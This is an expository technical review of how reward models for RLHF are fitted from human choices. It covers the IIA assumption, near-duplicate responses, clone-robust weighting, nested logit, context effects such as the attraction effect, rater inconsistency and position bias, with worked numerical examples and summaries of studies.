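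Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give a text example in *RLHF and IIA*, using three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If dogs and cats are equally popular, Luce's model gives "dog" half the choices against "cat", but only a third when "feline" is also on the list. Almost any answer has many equivalent wordings, so Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences for text do not satisfy IIA.

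### Consistent people can break IIA together

IIA can fail for a group even if every person in it is perfectly consistent. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2024), in *Discrete Choice & Applications*, give an example with three kinds of commuter. Each commuter attaches a fixed value to every option and always takes the one with the highest value.

| Share of commuters | First bus | Bike | Second bus |
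|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| 25% | 100 | 1 | 75 |
| 25% | 75 | 1 | 100 |

The group splits evenly between the bike and the first bus. When the second bus becomes available, a quarter of the group switches to it from the first bus, so the shares become 50% for the bike and 25% for each bus. The odds of choosing the bike over the first bus double from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's preference between those two has changed.

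IIA fails here because people who like one bus also like the other, so the errors for the two buses are correlated. The derivation of Luce's formula assumes that errors are independent. Fixed opinions alone don't break IIA, as the population with Plackett-Luce rankings in the first section showed.

IIA can also fail for a group in which every rater follows Luce's formula. Suppose half the raters have weights of 9 for "dog" and 1 each for "cat" and "feline", and the other half have weights of 1, 9 and 9. The group picks "dog" over "cat" half the time. From all three, it picks "dog" 44% of the time and "cat" 28%, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.5. The cause is that the raters have different utilities, so the failure of the shared-utility assumption has brought down IIA as well. (One person's preference between two responses may also shift with what else is on the screen, which is a separate problem.)

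### How a majority loses

Xu and colleagues work out how near-duplicates affect a reward model, using an example in which 60% of raters like only type-1 responses and 40% like only type-2 responses. A rater who sees several responses of the preferred type picks one of them at random. Let A₁ and A₂ be two type-1 responses and B a type-2 response. If raters see only A₁ and B, 60% pick A₁. If they see all three, the majority splits evenly between A₁ and A₂, so each gets 30% of the votes and B gets 40%.

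A reward model fitted to this winner feedback matches the shares exactly by giving B a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than the other two. Because the fit is perfect, neither more data nor a test on new choices from the same set would reveal a problem. Yet a developer who uses these rewards to pick the best response will always pick B, which most raters reject.

A strong KL penalty can hide the error. If the three responses start out equally likely, a policy trained with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so type 1 still gets 60% in total. With β = 0.1, B gets 90%.

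### The same raters, three estimators

Xu and colleagues calculate this only for winner feedback. The following extension to rankings is not in their paper. Suppose the same people rank all three responses. The 60% put A₁ and A₂ first, in random order, and B last, while the 40% put B first.

Rank-breaking turns these rankings into pairs in which A₁ beats B 60% of the time, just as in a direct comparison. B's fitted reward is then lower than A₁'s, by a gap of ln(2/3), or −0.41. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood also gets the order right, but it exaggerates the gap. If A₁ and A₂ have weight 1 and B has weight w, the average log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

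$$0.4 \ln w - \ln(2 + w) - 0.6 \ln(1 + w).$$

This is highest at w = 1/2, which makes the gap ln(1/2), or −0.69. The likelihood treats each ranking as two choices. In the first, B gets more votes than either of the other responses, which raises its reward. B is still available for the second only if the rater belongs to the majority, so it always loses that choice, which lowers its reward by more than the first choice raises it.

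The next table repeats the calculation for other choice sets. It shows the fitted odds of a type-1 response against a type-2 response, which would be 1.5 if raters compared the two directly.

| Type-1 and type-2 responses in the set | Winner feedback | Rankings, rank-breaking | Rankings, full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.41 |
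| 1 and 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 1 and 4 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

Duplicates hurt their own type under winner feedback, because they split its votes, but help it under the full likelihood, where four copies of the minority's response are enough to put it ahead. Only rank-breaking gives the same answer in every row, because a rater with fixed opinions who ranks the whole set will put A₁ and B in the same order whatever else is in it. InstructGPT's method was therefore safe from this error, while the K-wise loss of the Starling models is exposed to it.

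Splitting winner feedback into pairs does not have the same advantage, although Xu and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy. In the set of A₁, A₂ and B, B beats A₁ in 40% of the rounds and A₁ beats B in 30%, so the fitted gap is still ln(4/3). Saha and Gopalan's algorithms can produce the same error.

### How many duplicates it takes

In practice, a language model writes the responses, and the mix of types varies from set to set. Suppose the starting model writes a type-1 response with probability ζ, and raters name the best of K responses. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the trained policy ends up writing only type-2 responses if the share of raters who prefer type 1 is below

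$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{K}}{1 - \zeta^{K} - (1 - \zeta)^{K}}.$$

F is the average share of type-1 responses in the sets that contain both types. Sets with only one type don't show which type is better. Type 1 gets the lower reward if raters choose it from the mixed sets less often than F, the rate expected from picking at random.

| Responses per set | F for a base rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|
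| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.77 |

For pairs, the threshold F is 0.5 at any base rate, so the majority's type always gets the higher reward. With a base rate of 0.8, a 60% majority is exactly at the threshold for sets of three, so both types get the same reward. For sets of four, the same majority is below the threshold, so the minority's type gets the higher reward. If the starting model writes both types equally often, F is 0.5 for sets of any size. The risk of giving the minority's type the higher reward is therefore greatest when the model already writes mostly what the majority likes.

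The same result holds for DPO. In simulations with 60% of raters preferring type 1 and a base rate of 0.8, both DPO and standard RLHF learned to write type 1 when trained on choices from pairs and type 2 when trained on choices from larger sets.

The complete switch to type 2 also depends on Xu and colleagues multiplying the reward by the number of choices in the dataset while leaving the KL penalty unchanged, which makes the penalty matter less as the data grow. If the penalty's weight relative to the reward, β, is fixed instead, the policy moves less far. For sets of four, the fitted reward is 0.30 higher for type 2, so a policy that starts with 80% type-1 responses would end with 75% if β = 1 and with 17% if β = 0.1.

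### A test with simulated raters

Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on generated text. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also stood in for the raters. The researchers told it to look for a concise answer in 30% of choices and to choose as someone who wanted to learn more in the other 70%. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one response from GPT-3.5 in both sets, but one response from GPT-4 in the first set and three in the second.

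The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the choice set contained one GPT-4 response or three alongside the GPT-3.5 response. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), that share would have risen to 87.5% with three. Because it stayed at about 70%, each of the three GPT-4 responses got about 23% of the choices on average, while the GPT-3.5 response got 30%. A model fitted to these choices should therefore score GPT-3.5 higher.

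The reward models did tend to make this mistake. They were built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and the test consisted of 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, they agreed with the simulated rater about 70% of the time. After training on sets of four, they agreed less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. (The paper's explanation contains a slip. It says that, under IIA, going from one informative response to three would raise a concise response's share from 2/5 to 2/3, but the share would fall to 2/11.)

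The experiment shows that a real network makes the predicted error, and Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. It does not measure how often the error occurs in practice, because they deliberately put three similar responses into every large set and used GPT-4's choices, which may not resemble people's. Developers who collect only pairs avoid this error. The error matters more for products that collect winner feedback in everyday use, such as a support tool that drafts several replies and records which one the agent sends.

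### When the policy's probabilities are the rewards

Some training methods fail even when people choose between only two responses. One is inclusive learning, which aims to produce a policy that reflects the variety of people's preferences. It uses the policy's log-probability for a response as that response's reward, without a separate reward model, and fits these rewards to people's choices with Luce's formula.

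Suppose there are 10 ways to write a type-1 response and m ways to write a type-2 response, all equally likely within their type. To match a 60–40 split in pairwise choices, each type-1 response must be 1.5 times as probable as each type-2 response. The total probability of type 1 is then

$$\frac{10 \times 1.5}{10 \times 1.5 + m} = \frac{15}{15 + m}.$$

With 10 type-2 wordings this is 60%, as intended, but it falls to 13% with 100 and 1.5% with 1,000, even though the raters' choices are the same. Xu and colleagues prove that the same failure affects sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which trains the policy to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten. They did not test this on a real language model.

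DPO avoids the problem with pairs because it measures each response's probability relative to the starting model's. A response that is one of many equivalent wordings starts with a low probability, and only the change from that level counts as reward. With a base rate of 0.8 and β = 1, the odds of type 1 rise from 4 to 6 (a probability of 86%), however many wordings each type has.

### Giving duplicates less weight

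Voting theorists call a voting rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate can't change the winner, except from one copy to another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt this idea to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if the change in fitted rewards from adding a response becomes arbitrarily small as that response gets closer to an existing one. To exclude sampling noise, they assume the observed win rate for every pair equals the true one.

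The standard Bradley-Terry fit is not robust to near-duplicates, even though raters see only pairs. In one counterexample, a population with three types of rater prefers response a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time, and c to a 55% of the time. No set of utilities can reproduce this cycle. If every pair counts equally, the standard fit with a penalty on large rewards ranks the responses by their average win rate. Counting each response as winning half the time against itself, the averages are 53% for a, 50% for b and 47% for c.

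If we add an exact copy of c, b gets credit twice for usually beating c, so its average rises to 53% while a's falls to 51%. The top response changes from a to b, even though the copy adds no information about either. This can't happen with Xu and colleagues' two types, because Bradley-Terry weights fit all their pairwise win rates. So with enough pairwise data, duplicates change the order only if the model is misspecified.

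Procaccia and colleagues repair the fit by weighting each response. They represent responses as points in a space and set a response's weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. Adding a copy divides the original's weight between the two and leaves the total unchanged. If a, b and c each start with a third of the weight, c and its copy share c's third, and a stays first. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones as long as each rater's utilities change smoothly across the space.

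A test of the method used the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of rater who cared about these topics to different degrees. A second dataset added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-duplicate of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted fit.

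Procaccia and colleagues chose a population in which clones would cause problems, and they say the result doesn't show how common such cases are. The weights also can't correct winner feedback from larger sets. When the set is A₁, A₂ and B, B wins four out of every seven rounds won by either A₁ or B, and changing the weight on that pair does not change the ratio.

The weights can differ sharply between nearly identical responses. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, a response in one corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. After a near-copy is added beside it, the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original has 0.025. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) criticises this unequal treatment and shows that the weights can also jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, construct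 weights that change continuously and work with any measure of distance. These weights also limit how much influence someone can gain by adding near-duplicates to the data, however many they add.

All of these methods need a distance measure that reflects what raters care about. "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" differ by one word, and a method that treats them as near-copies will give too little weight to the comparison that matters most.

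### Grouping similar responses into nests

Economists usually handle the two buses with a model called nested logit. It groups similar options into nests and splits the choice into two steps, first a nest and then an option within it. For an option i in nest B,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda_B I_B}}{\sum_C e^{\lambda_C I_C}} \times \frac{e^{u_i/\lambda_B}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/\lambda_B}}, \qquad I_B = \ln \sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/\lambda_B}.$$

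I_B is the inclusive value, which measures the nest's overall attractiveness. The dissimilarity parameter λ_B lies between 0 and 1 if the model is right. SAS's *Nested Logit* notes that the model reduces to the plain logit when every λ is 1. If the car and both buses have equal utility, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), where λ is the bus nest's parameter. This share is a third when λ = 1, 41% when λ = 0.5, and close to half as λ approaches 0.

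Nested logit can correct the reward of the minority's response, but it needs more than choices from the full set of A₁, A₂ and B. With only those choices, every λ between 0 and 1 fits the shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 equally well, so the fitted odds of A₁ against B could be anything from 0.75 to 1.5. The developer also needs choices from pairs, or from sets with other numbers of duplicates, to estimate how far A₁ and A₂ act as one option.

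Analysts traditionally used intuition to decide which options belong in each nest, then tested whether the nests improved the fit. In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) devised the first algorithm that finds the nests from choices. If the algorithm can query the exact choice probabilities for any set, its running time grows with the square of the number of options, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For real data, where most sets never appear, they use a modified version.

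They also tested IIA on real choices. If IIA holds, certain quantities calculated from different choice sets must have the same distribution, which a statistical test can check. The data included clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results, the genres that listeners played next on the music site Last.fm, and choices of transport. In *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice* (2017), Tomkins summed up the evidence on whether IIA holds as "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". Nested logit with the learned nests predicted choices better than the plain logit.

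This is better evidence about people than a simulation, but it concerns restaurants and songs, not answers to prompts. In click data, different people may also see different choice sets. Searches in a business district and a student quarter could show different lists of restaurants to people with different tastes. The odds between two restaurants on both lists would then differ even if neither list affected anyone's choice. An experiment that assigns choice sets to raters at random would avoid this problem.

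A language model's answers are also harder to group than buses. One answer might match a second only in content and a third only in tone, but nested logit requires each option to belong to one branch of a tree. Mixtures of logit models don't have this limitation and can approximate any random utility model, but they need data that show how raters' tastes differ.

### Training with other choice models

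In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) propose Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which generalises DPO. Like DPO, it expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, but it allows other choice models in the likelihood.

Besides the MNL model, Tang and Feng use one called Mallows-RMJ, which assumes a central ranking of all responses and depends only on the order. In a set of K responses, the chance of picking the one in place d + 1 is

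$$\frac{\phi^d}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}},$$

where φ lies between 0 and 1. The better of two responses therefore wins equally often whether it is slightly or vastly better. This model breaks IIA. With φ = 0.5, the odds of the first response against the last are 4 to 1 in a set of three, and 2 to 1 once the middle one is gone.

Abandoning IIA doesn't by itself solve the problem of duplicates, though. For the set of A₁, A₂ and B, the central ranking that best fits the 60–40 population still puts B first. This happens with both winner feedback and full rankings, even though both estimators based on Luce's model got the order right from full rankings. Tang and Feng require that the choice set affect the outcome only through the rewards of its responses. Read strictly, this requirement rules out any correction for duplicates, because the similarity of responses can't be inferred from their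 rewards. Tang and Feng mention nested logit as another random utility model, but using it would also require specifying the nests.

In their main experiment, Tang and Feng trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives the percentage of test answers that a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

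| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two of five | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| MNL, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| MNL, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses beats DPO by 13 percentage points on the ordinary AlpacaEval measure and by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard, but by less than one point on the length-controlled AlpacaEval measure. SimPO, another existing method, scores higher than both on the length-controlled measure, at 44.2%. With Gemma 2 9B, Mallows-RMJ was ahead of DPO on the ordinary AlpacaEval measure and behind it on the length-controlled one. With Mistral 7B, it was well ahead on both measures.

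Rank-breaking, the safest method in the two-type example, did worst of the methods in the table. The two results are compatible because all the feedback in Tang and Feng's experiments came from a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. It gives each response one score, so the feedback didn't come from groups with different tastes, whose votes duplicates could have split.

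## Does a rater's choice between two responses depend on what else is shown?

The commuters in the previous section broke IIA as a group, although none of them changed their mind about the bike when the second bus arrived. A single person's preference between two options can also shift when a third appears. Psychologists and marketing researchers call such shifts context effects and have mostly studied three of them.

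### Similarity, compromise and attraction

In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. Suppose a rater sometimes looks for brevity and sometimes for detail, and so picks a short answer over a detailed one half the time. If a second detailed answer is added, the rater still picks the short one half the time and each detailed one a quarter of the time. The odds of picking the short answer over the first detailed one rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

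In the compromise effect, an option gains by lying between two extremes. Suppose a rater is equally likely to pick a 100-word answer or a 300-word one. If a 600-word answer is also shown, the probabilities might become 30%, 45% and 25%. The odds of picking the 300-word answer over the 100-word one rise from 1 to 1.5 because 300 words now looks moderate.

In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is added to the set. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked students to choose between two cars. The first scored 100 for ride quality and did 27 miles to the gallon, and the second scored 80 and did 33. The first car got 44% of the choices. When the set also contained a third car that matched the first on ride quality but did only 24 miles to the gallon, the first car got 66%. Researchers call the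 third car the decoy, the first the target, and the second the competitor.

All three effects break IIA. The attraction effect also breaks a much weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option c never raises the chance of picking another option a:

$$P(a, S \cup \{c\}) \le P(a, S).$$

In the examples of the similarity and compromise effects, no original option gains share. The target car gains 22 percentage points.

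### Why no random utility model fits

Under a random utility model, a rater picks the response with the highest utility at that moment. If that response is *a*, the same utilities would also put *a* first in any smaller set that contains it. Adding an option therefore cannot raise the chance of picking *a*.

This argument assumes only that adding an option doesn't change the utilities of the others. The errors can have any distribution and needn't be independent, so the argument covers Luce's model, Thurstone's normal errors, nested logit with dissimilarity parameters between 0 and 1, and any mixture of people with different tastes. None of these can reproduce the shares for the cars. The attraction effect suggests that a new option does change the utilities of the others.

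The effect on a reward model can be large. The MNL model gives the target a reward 0.24 lower than the competitor's when fitted to choices between the two cars, but at least 0.66 higher when fitted to choices from all three. Rank-breaking handled duplicates correctly for raters with fixed opinions, but it does not help here, because the raters' own order of the two cars changes when the third is shown.

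### How strong is the evidence?

Huber and his co-authors tested 153 business students on six kinds of product, including beers, restaurants and television sets, and described each option with two numbers. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gain was about 13 points when the decoy was worse on the target's weak attribute, as with the car's mileage, and 4 points when it was worse on the target's strong attribute.

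The attraction effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, down from 56%. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 69 went in the direction the effect predicts and 40 went the other way. If the 40 were ordinary changes of mind, about as many of the 69 probably were too. On that assumption, about 80 of the 541 choices, or 15%, switched for reasons unrelated to the decoy, even though each product had only two attributes.

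Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found context effects in a task where personal taste plays no part. Students chose which of three rectangles had the largest area, with height and width taking the place of price and quality. The attraction effect appeared in 69% of students with the most effective type of decoy, the similarity effect in 69% and the compromise effect in 66%, although the compromise effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Each student made 720 choices, so these shifts occurred within individuals. But the experiments compared sets of three only with other sets of three, which tests IIA but not regularity.

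Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, could not replicate the rectangle result. They argue that the attraction effect occurs only when every attribute is given as a number. In 19 studies they let people taste drinks, look at photographs of rooms or read the titles of films, and the decoy never significantly raised the target's share. On average, the target lost 5.9 percentage points and the decoy received 6.2, so the competitor's share hardly changed. Under Luce's formula, the decoy would have drawn from the target and the competitor in proportion to their original shares. These decoys drew almost entirely from the target, which they resembled, and this is the similarity effect.

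A bad decoy can lower the share of the target, the option it resembles. In one of the 19 studies, the target was an ordinary spring water, and the decoy was another spring water called Duck Fart. Only 2% of people picked the decoy, yet the target's share fell from 70% to 52%. The competitor's share must have risen from 30% to about 46%, which violates regularity in favour of the competitor instead of the target.

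Frederick and his co-authors tested the role of numbers directly by offering people a choice between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, with or without a decoy that was slightly worse than the large prize. Some people saw the chance of winning as a number, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Participants | Chance of winning appears as | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
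|---|---|---|---|
| 507 | a number | 14% | 28% |
| 507 | a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 791 | a number | 21% | 37% |
| 791 | a wheel | 34% | 35% |

*Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* likewise describes the effect as robust for numeric options and rare for visual ones. The use of numbers may not fully explain this difference, though. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, propose that the effect needs a decoy that is plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the competitor. A rectangle with an area of 40 is worse than either of two rectangles with areas of 50, so it favours neither. When they used star-like shapes that met their condition, the attraction effect appeared in a triangular layout where earlier studies had found the reverse. Rectangles in that layout produced no effect on average.

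If people choose by comparing options two at a time and counting wins, a decoy's effect depends on which pairs they compare. *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* tested this with 18 participants, who could view only two of three options at a time. Of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, the target got 58% when participants couldn't view the competitor beside the decoy, and 43% when they couldn't view the target beside the decoy. The sample is small and the reversal was an exploratory finding, but it suggests the layout of a rating screen could matter.

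Across 23 papers with 29,538 observations, the meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* found that all three effects reliably change the relative shares of the original options. This is good evidence that individuals violate IIA, but how much and in which direction depends heavily on how the options are presented.

### From products to text

None of these experiments asked people to judge a language model's answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments on products described in words. Frederick and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment whose descriptions combined words with numerical ratings, and found the attraction effect again. When they removed the ratings and kept the words, the effect disappeared.

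The attraction effect is also likely to be weak with long texts because they have many attributes. Huber and colleagues thought that a decoy's inferiority would matter less with more attributes, because people would find it harder to notice. Asking raters to score each response before choosing may not strengthen the effect, even though it would give them numbers to compare. In a third gambling study, Frederick and colleagues asked half of 511 people to estimate the chances on the wheels as numbers before they chose, and found no attraction effect in either half.

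The similarity effect is a more likely problem, because it appeared when the options weren't described with numbers, and because a language model often gives several similar answers to one prompt. Choices can be split among these near-duplicates even when they all come from a single rater, as well as when they come from a group.

A direct test would randomly assign raters to see the same two responses either alone or with a third. Xu and colleagues varied the choice set similarly but had GPT-4 make the choices. With human raters, a developer would need only about 480 choices with the third response and 480 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 59%, which is about the average shift that Huber and his co-authors found. Detecting a shift of 3 points would take about 4,300 of each.

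Developers can also avoid the question by showing raters only two responses at a time, so that no third response can shift the choice. But these choices can still be unstable.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when people form it while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many preference labels are of this kind and that others are non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion.

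In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, Ghafouri and her co-authors found 683 cases where one person had rated two identical or nearly identical items. In 136 of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general.

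PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, compared ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and her co-authors take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper also leaves open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

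Comparisons between two responses should suffer less from this problem than scores do. If a rater is more generous one day than another, both responses get higher scores and the difference between them stays the same. Ghafouri and her co-authors accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task, and that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly treat this as a weak preference, as Luce's formula does. Their objection concerns non-attitudes and variation that follows irrelevant features such as wording or order. Random answers about two greetings would at least lead a reward model to score the greetings about equally, whereas answers that depend on wording could teach it a preference the raters don't have.

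### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests whether raters notice when someone changes their answer. The method comes from choice-blindness experiments, in which people choose one of two faces and then often explain why they prefer the one they rejected. Wu had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu then presented the rejected response as the one the participant had selected and asked them to justify it.

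Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. In 21% of the cases, the written reasons clearly described the swapped response, as if the participant had chosen it. In another 34.5%, the reasons matched the original choice, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen, and the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. Many of the reasons participants gave also fitted their original choice, so those participants had kept some memory of it. Showing people the same pair again later would measure stability better, and Wu lists this as future work. More worryingly for developers, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

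Wu also measured how changed labels affect reward models by randomly flipping some of the labels in the same dataset. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters needed 33% flipped for the same effect. But flipping 30% reduced the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred response by only 4.5 percentage points.

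The Bradley-Terry model predicts this difference between the size of the rewards and their order. If a share s of labels flips at random, a win probability p becomes

$$p(1 - 2s) + s.$$

Flipping a share s of the labels at random moves p, the probability that the better response wins, toward one half. The better response still wins more often as long as s is below 50%. When about 20% of the labels flip, a reward gap of 2 shrinks to 1. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this.

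Flips do more harm when they are concentrated on pairs with small reward gaps. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, both models lost nearly all of the signal. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The first result is more worrying because real raters are probably least stable on close pairs. But Wu's test reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater with no view about a close pair would choose the worse response only about half the time.

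### Order, fatigue and drift

An option's position also affects whether people choose it. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

A rater's bias toward the response on the left can be modeled simply by adding a bonus c to that response's utility. If its true advantage over the other response is Δ, it wins with probability σ(Δ + c). When a developer always puts responses from a new model on the left, their fitted reward is too high by c. Random placement removes this error because each response gets the bonus half the time, but it also shrinks the fitted gaps between responses. If a rater picks the left of two equal responses 60% of the time, a true gap of 1 is fitted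 as 0.96. At 80%, it is fitted as 0.66. A developer who records the positions can estimate c and avoid the shrinkage, as long as the bonus is the same for every pair.

Random order also helps with fatigue. If raters become more careless as a session goes on but prompts come in random order, the reward gaps shrink to a similar extent for all prompts, and developers can correct this by tuning β. Tuning β doesn't work if raters always judge cooking answers in the morning and code in the afternoon, because the gaps then shrink more for code.

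Drift is a change in the standard raters use to choose, and one possible cause is that they learn what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. The participants judged recorded sequences of actions rather than text, but raters of text also form expectations of a model as they work. Shuffling the prompts would spread such a change evenly across them, but the fitted reward would still blend the old and new standards, and shuffling would not show which was right.

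### Hard comparisons or different tastes?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a close vote always implies a small difference in utility. But a vote can also be close because the options are hard to compare. If raters struggle to compare two long legal answers, they may split evenly even though one answer is much better, and the fitted difference in utility will be too small.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) tests whether comparison difficulty is needed to explain a group's choices. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. The product rule predicts 88% for the last pair. A model with a different link function would still predict at least 84%, because the gap in value between KitKat and Fruit Snacks has to be the largest of the three.

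Si shows that four groups of people with fixed tastes reproduce the figures exactly, so we can explain the figures without assuming that people find chocolate hard to compare with fruit.

| Order of preference | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Differences in taste between people can't explain every pattern of choices. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. If each person ranks the three in a fixed order, at least 80% must prefer A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C. Si proves that the pattern remains impossible even if people choose with some randomness, as long as each person's choice probabilities depend only on utilities. A single person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce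 this pattern.

Si generalises this reasoning into a test that computes every set of choice probabilities a mixture of such people could produce, measures how far the observed shares are from the nearest set, and checks whether sampling error could explain the distance. Si applied it to the snack choices and to a second experiment, in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences between people accounted for more of the real choices than comparison difficulty did, even though they could account for fewer patterns of randomly generated data.

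This means that a developer can't infer from pooled votes alone how hard a pair is to compare. Repeated choices by the same person would help, because a rater with a settled taste should give the same answer again, while one who finds the pair hard may not. Texts may still be harder to compare than snacks, which are familiar and don't require pages of reading.

### Language models as raters

Replacing people with language models does not remove context effects. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested three small models from 2024 on choices between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to pick the first option when all the options were good and a later one when they were poor. With three options, two of the models sometimes favoured the middle one, and GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle option from one group of plain colours. Yin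 and colleagues know of no earlier report of this middle-position bias in people or models, and they cite other work that found decoy effects in language models.

Because the direction of the bias depended on quality, a single position bonus would not correct it. When output was set to be nearly deterministic, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time when comparing two colours from the same quality group. Swapping the order and averaging then gives each colour half the votes, which looks like indifference. When Yin and her co-authors made the output more random and repeated each question many times, they found a statistically significant preference in 8 of 12 combinations of model and quality group.

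## What does a single reward model recover when raters want different things?

Even if raters see only two responses at a time and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a reward model can go wrong when they want different things. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer B to A by 4 units. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517.$$

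A reward model fitted to these choices scores A above B by ln(0.517/0.483), or 0.07. But B's average utility is higher by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. More data only makes the estimate of 0.07 more precise, with a standard error of 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.002 after a million.

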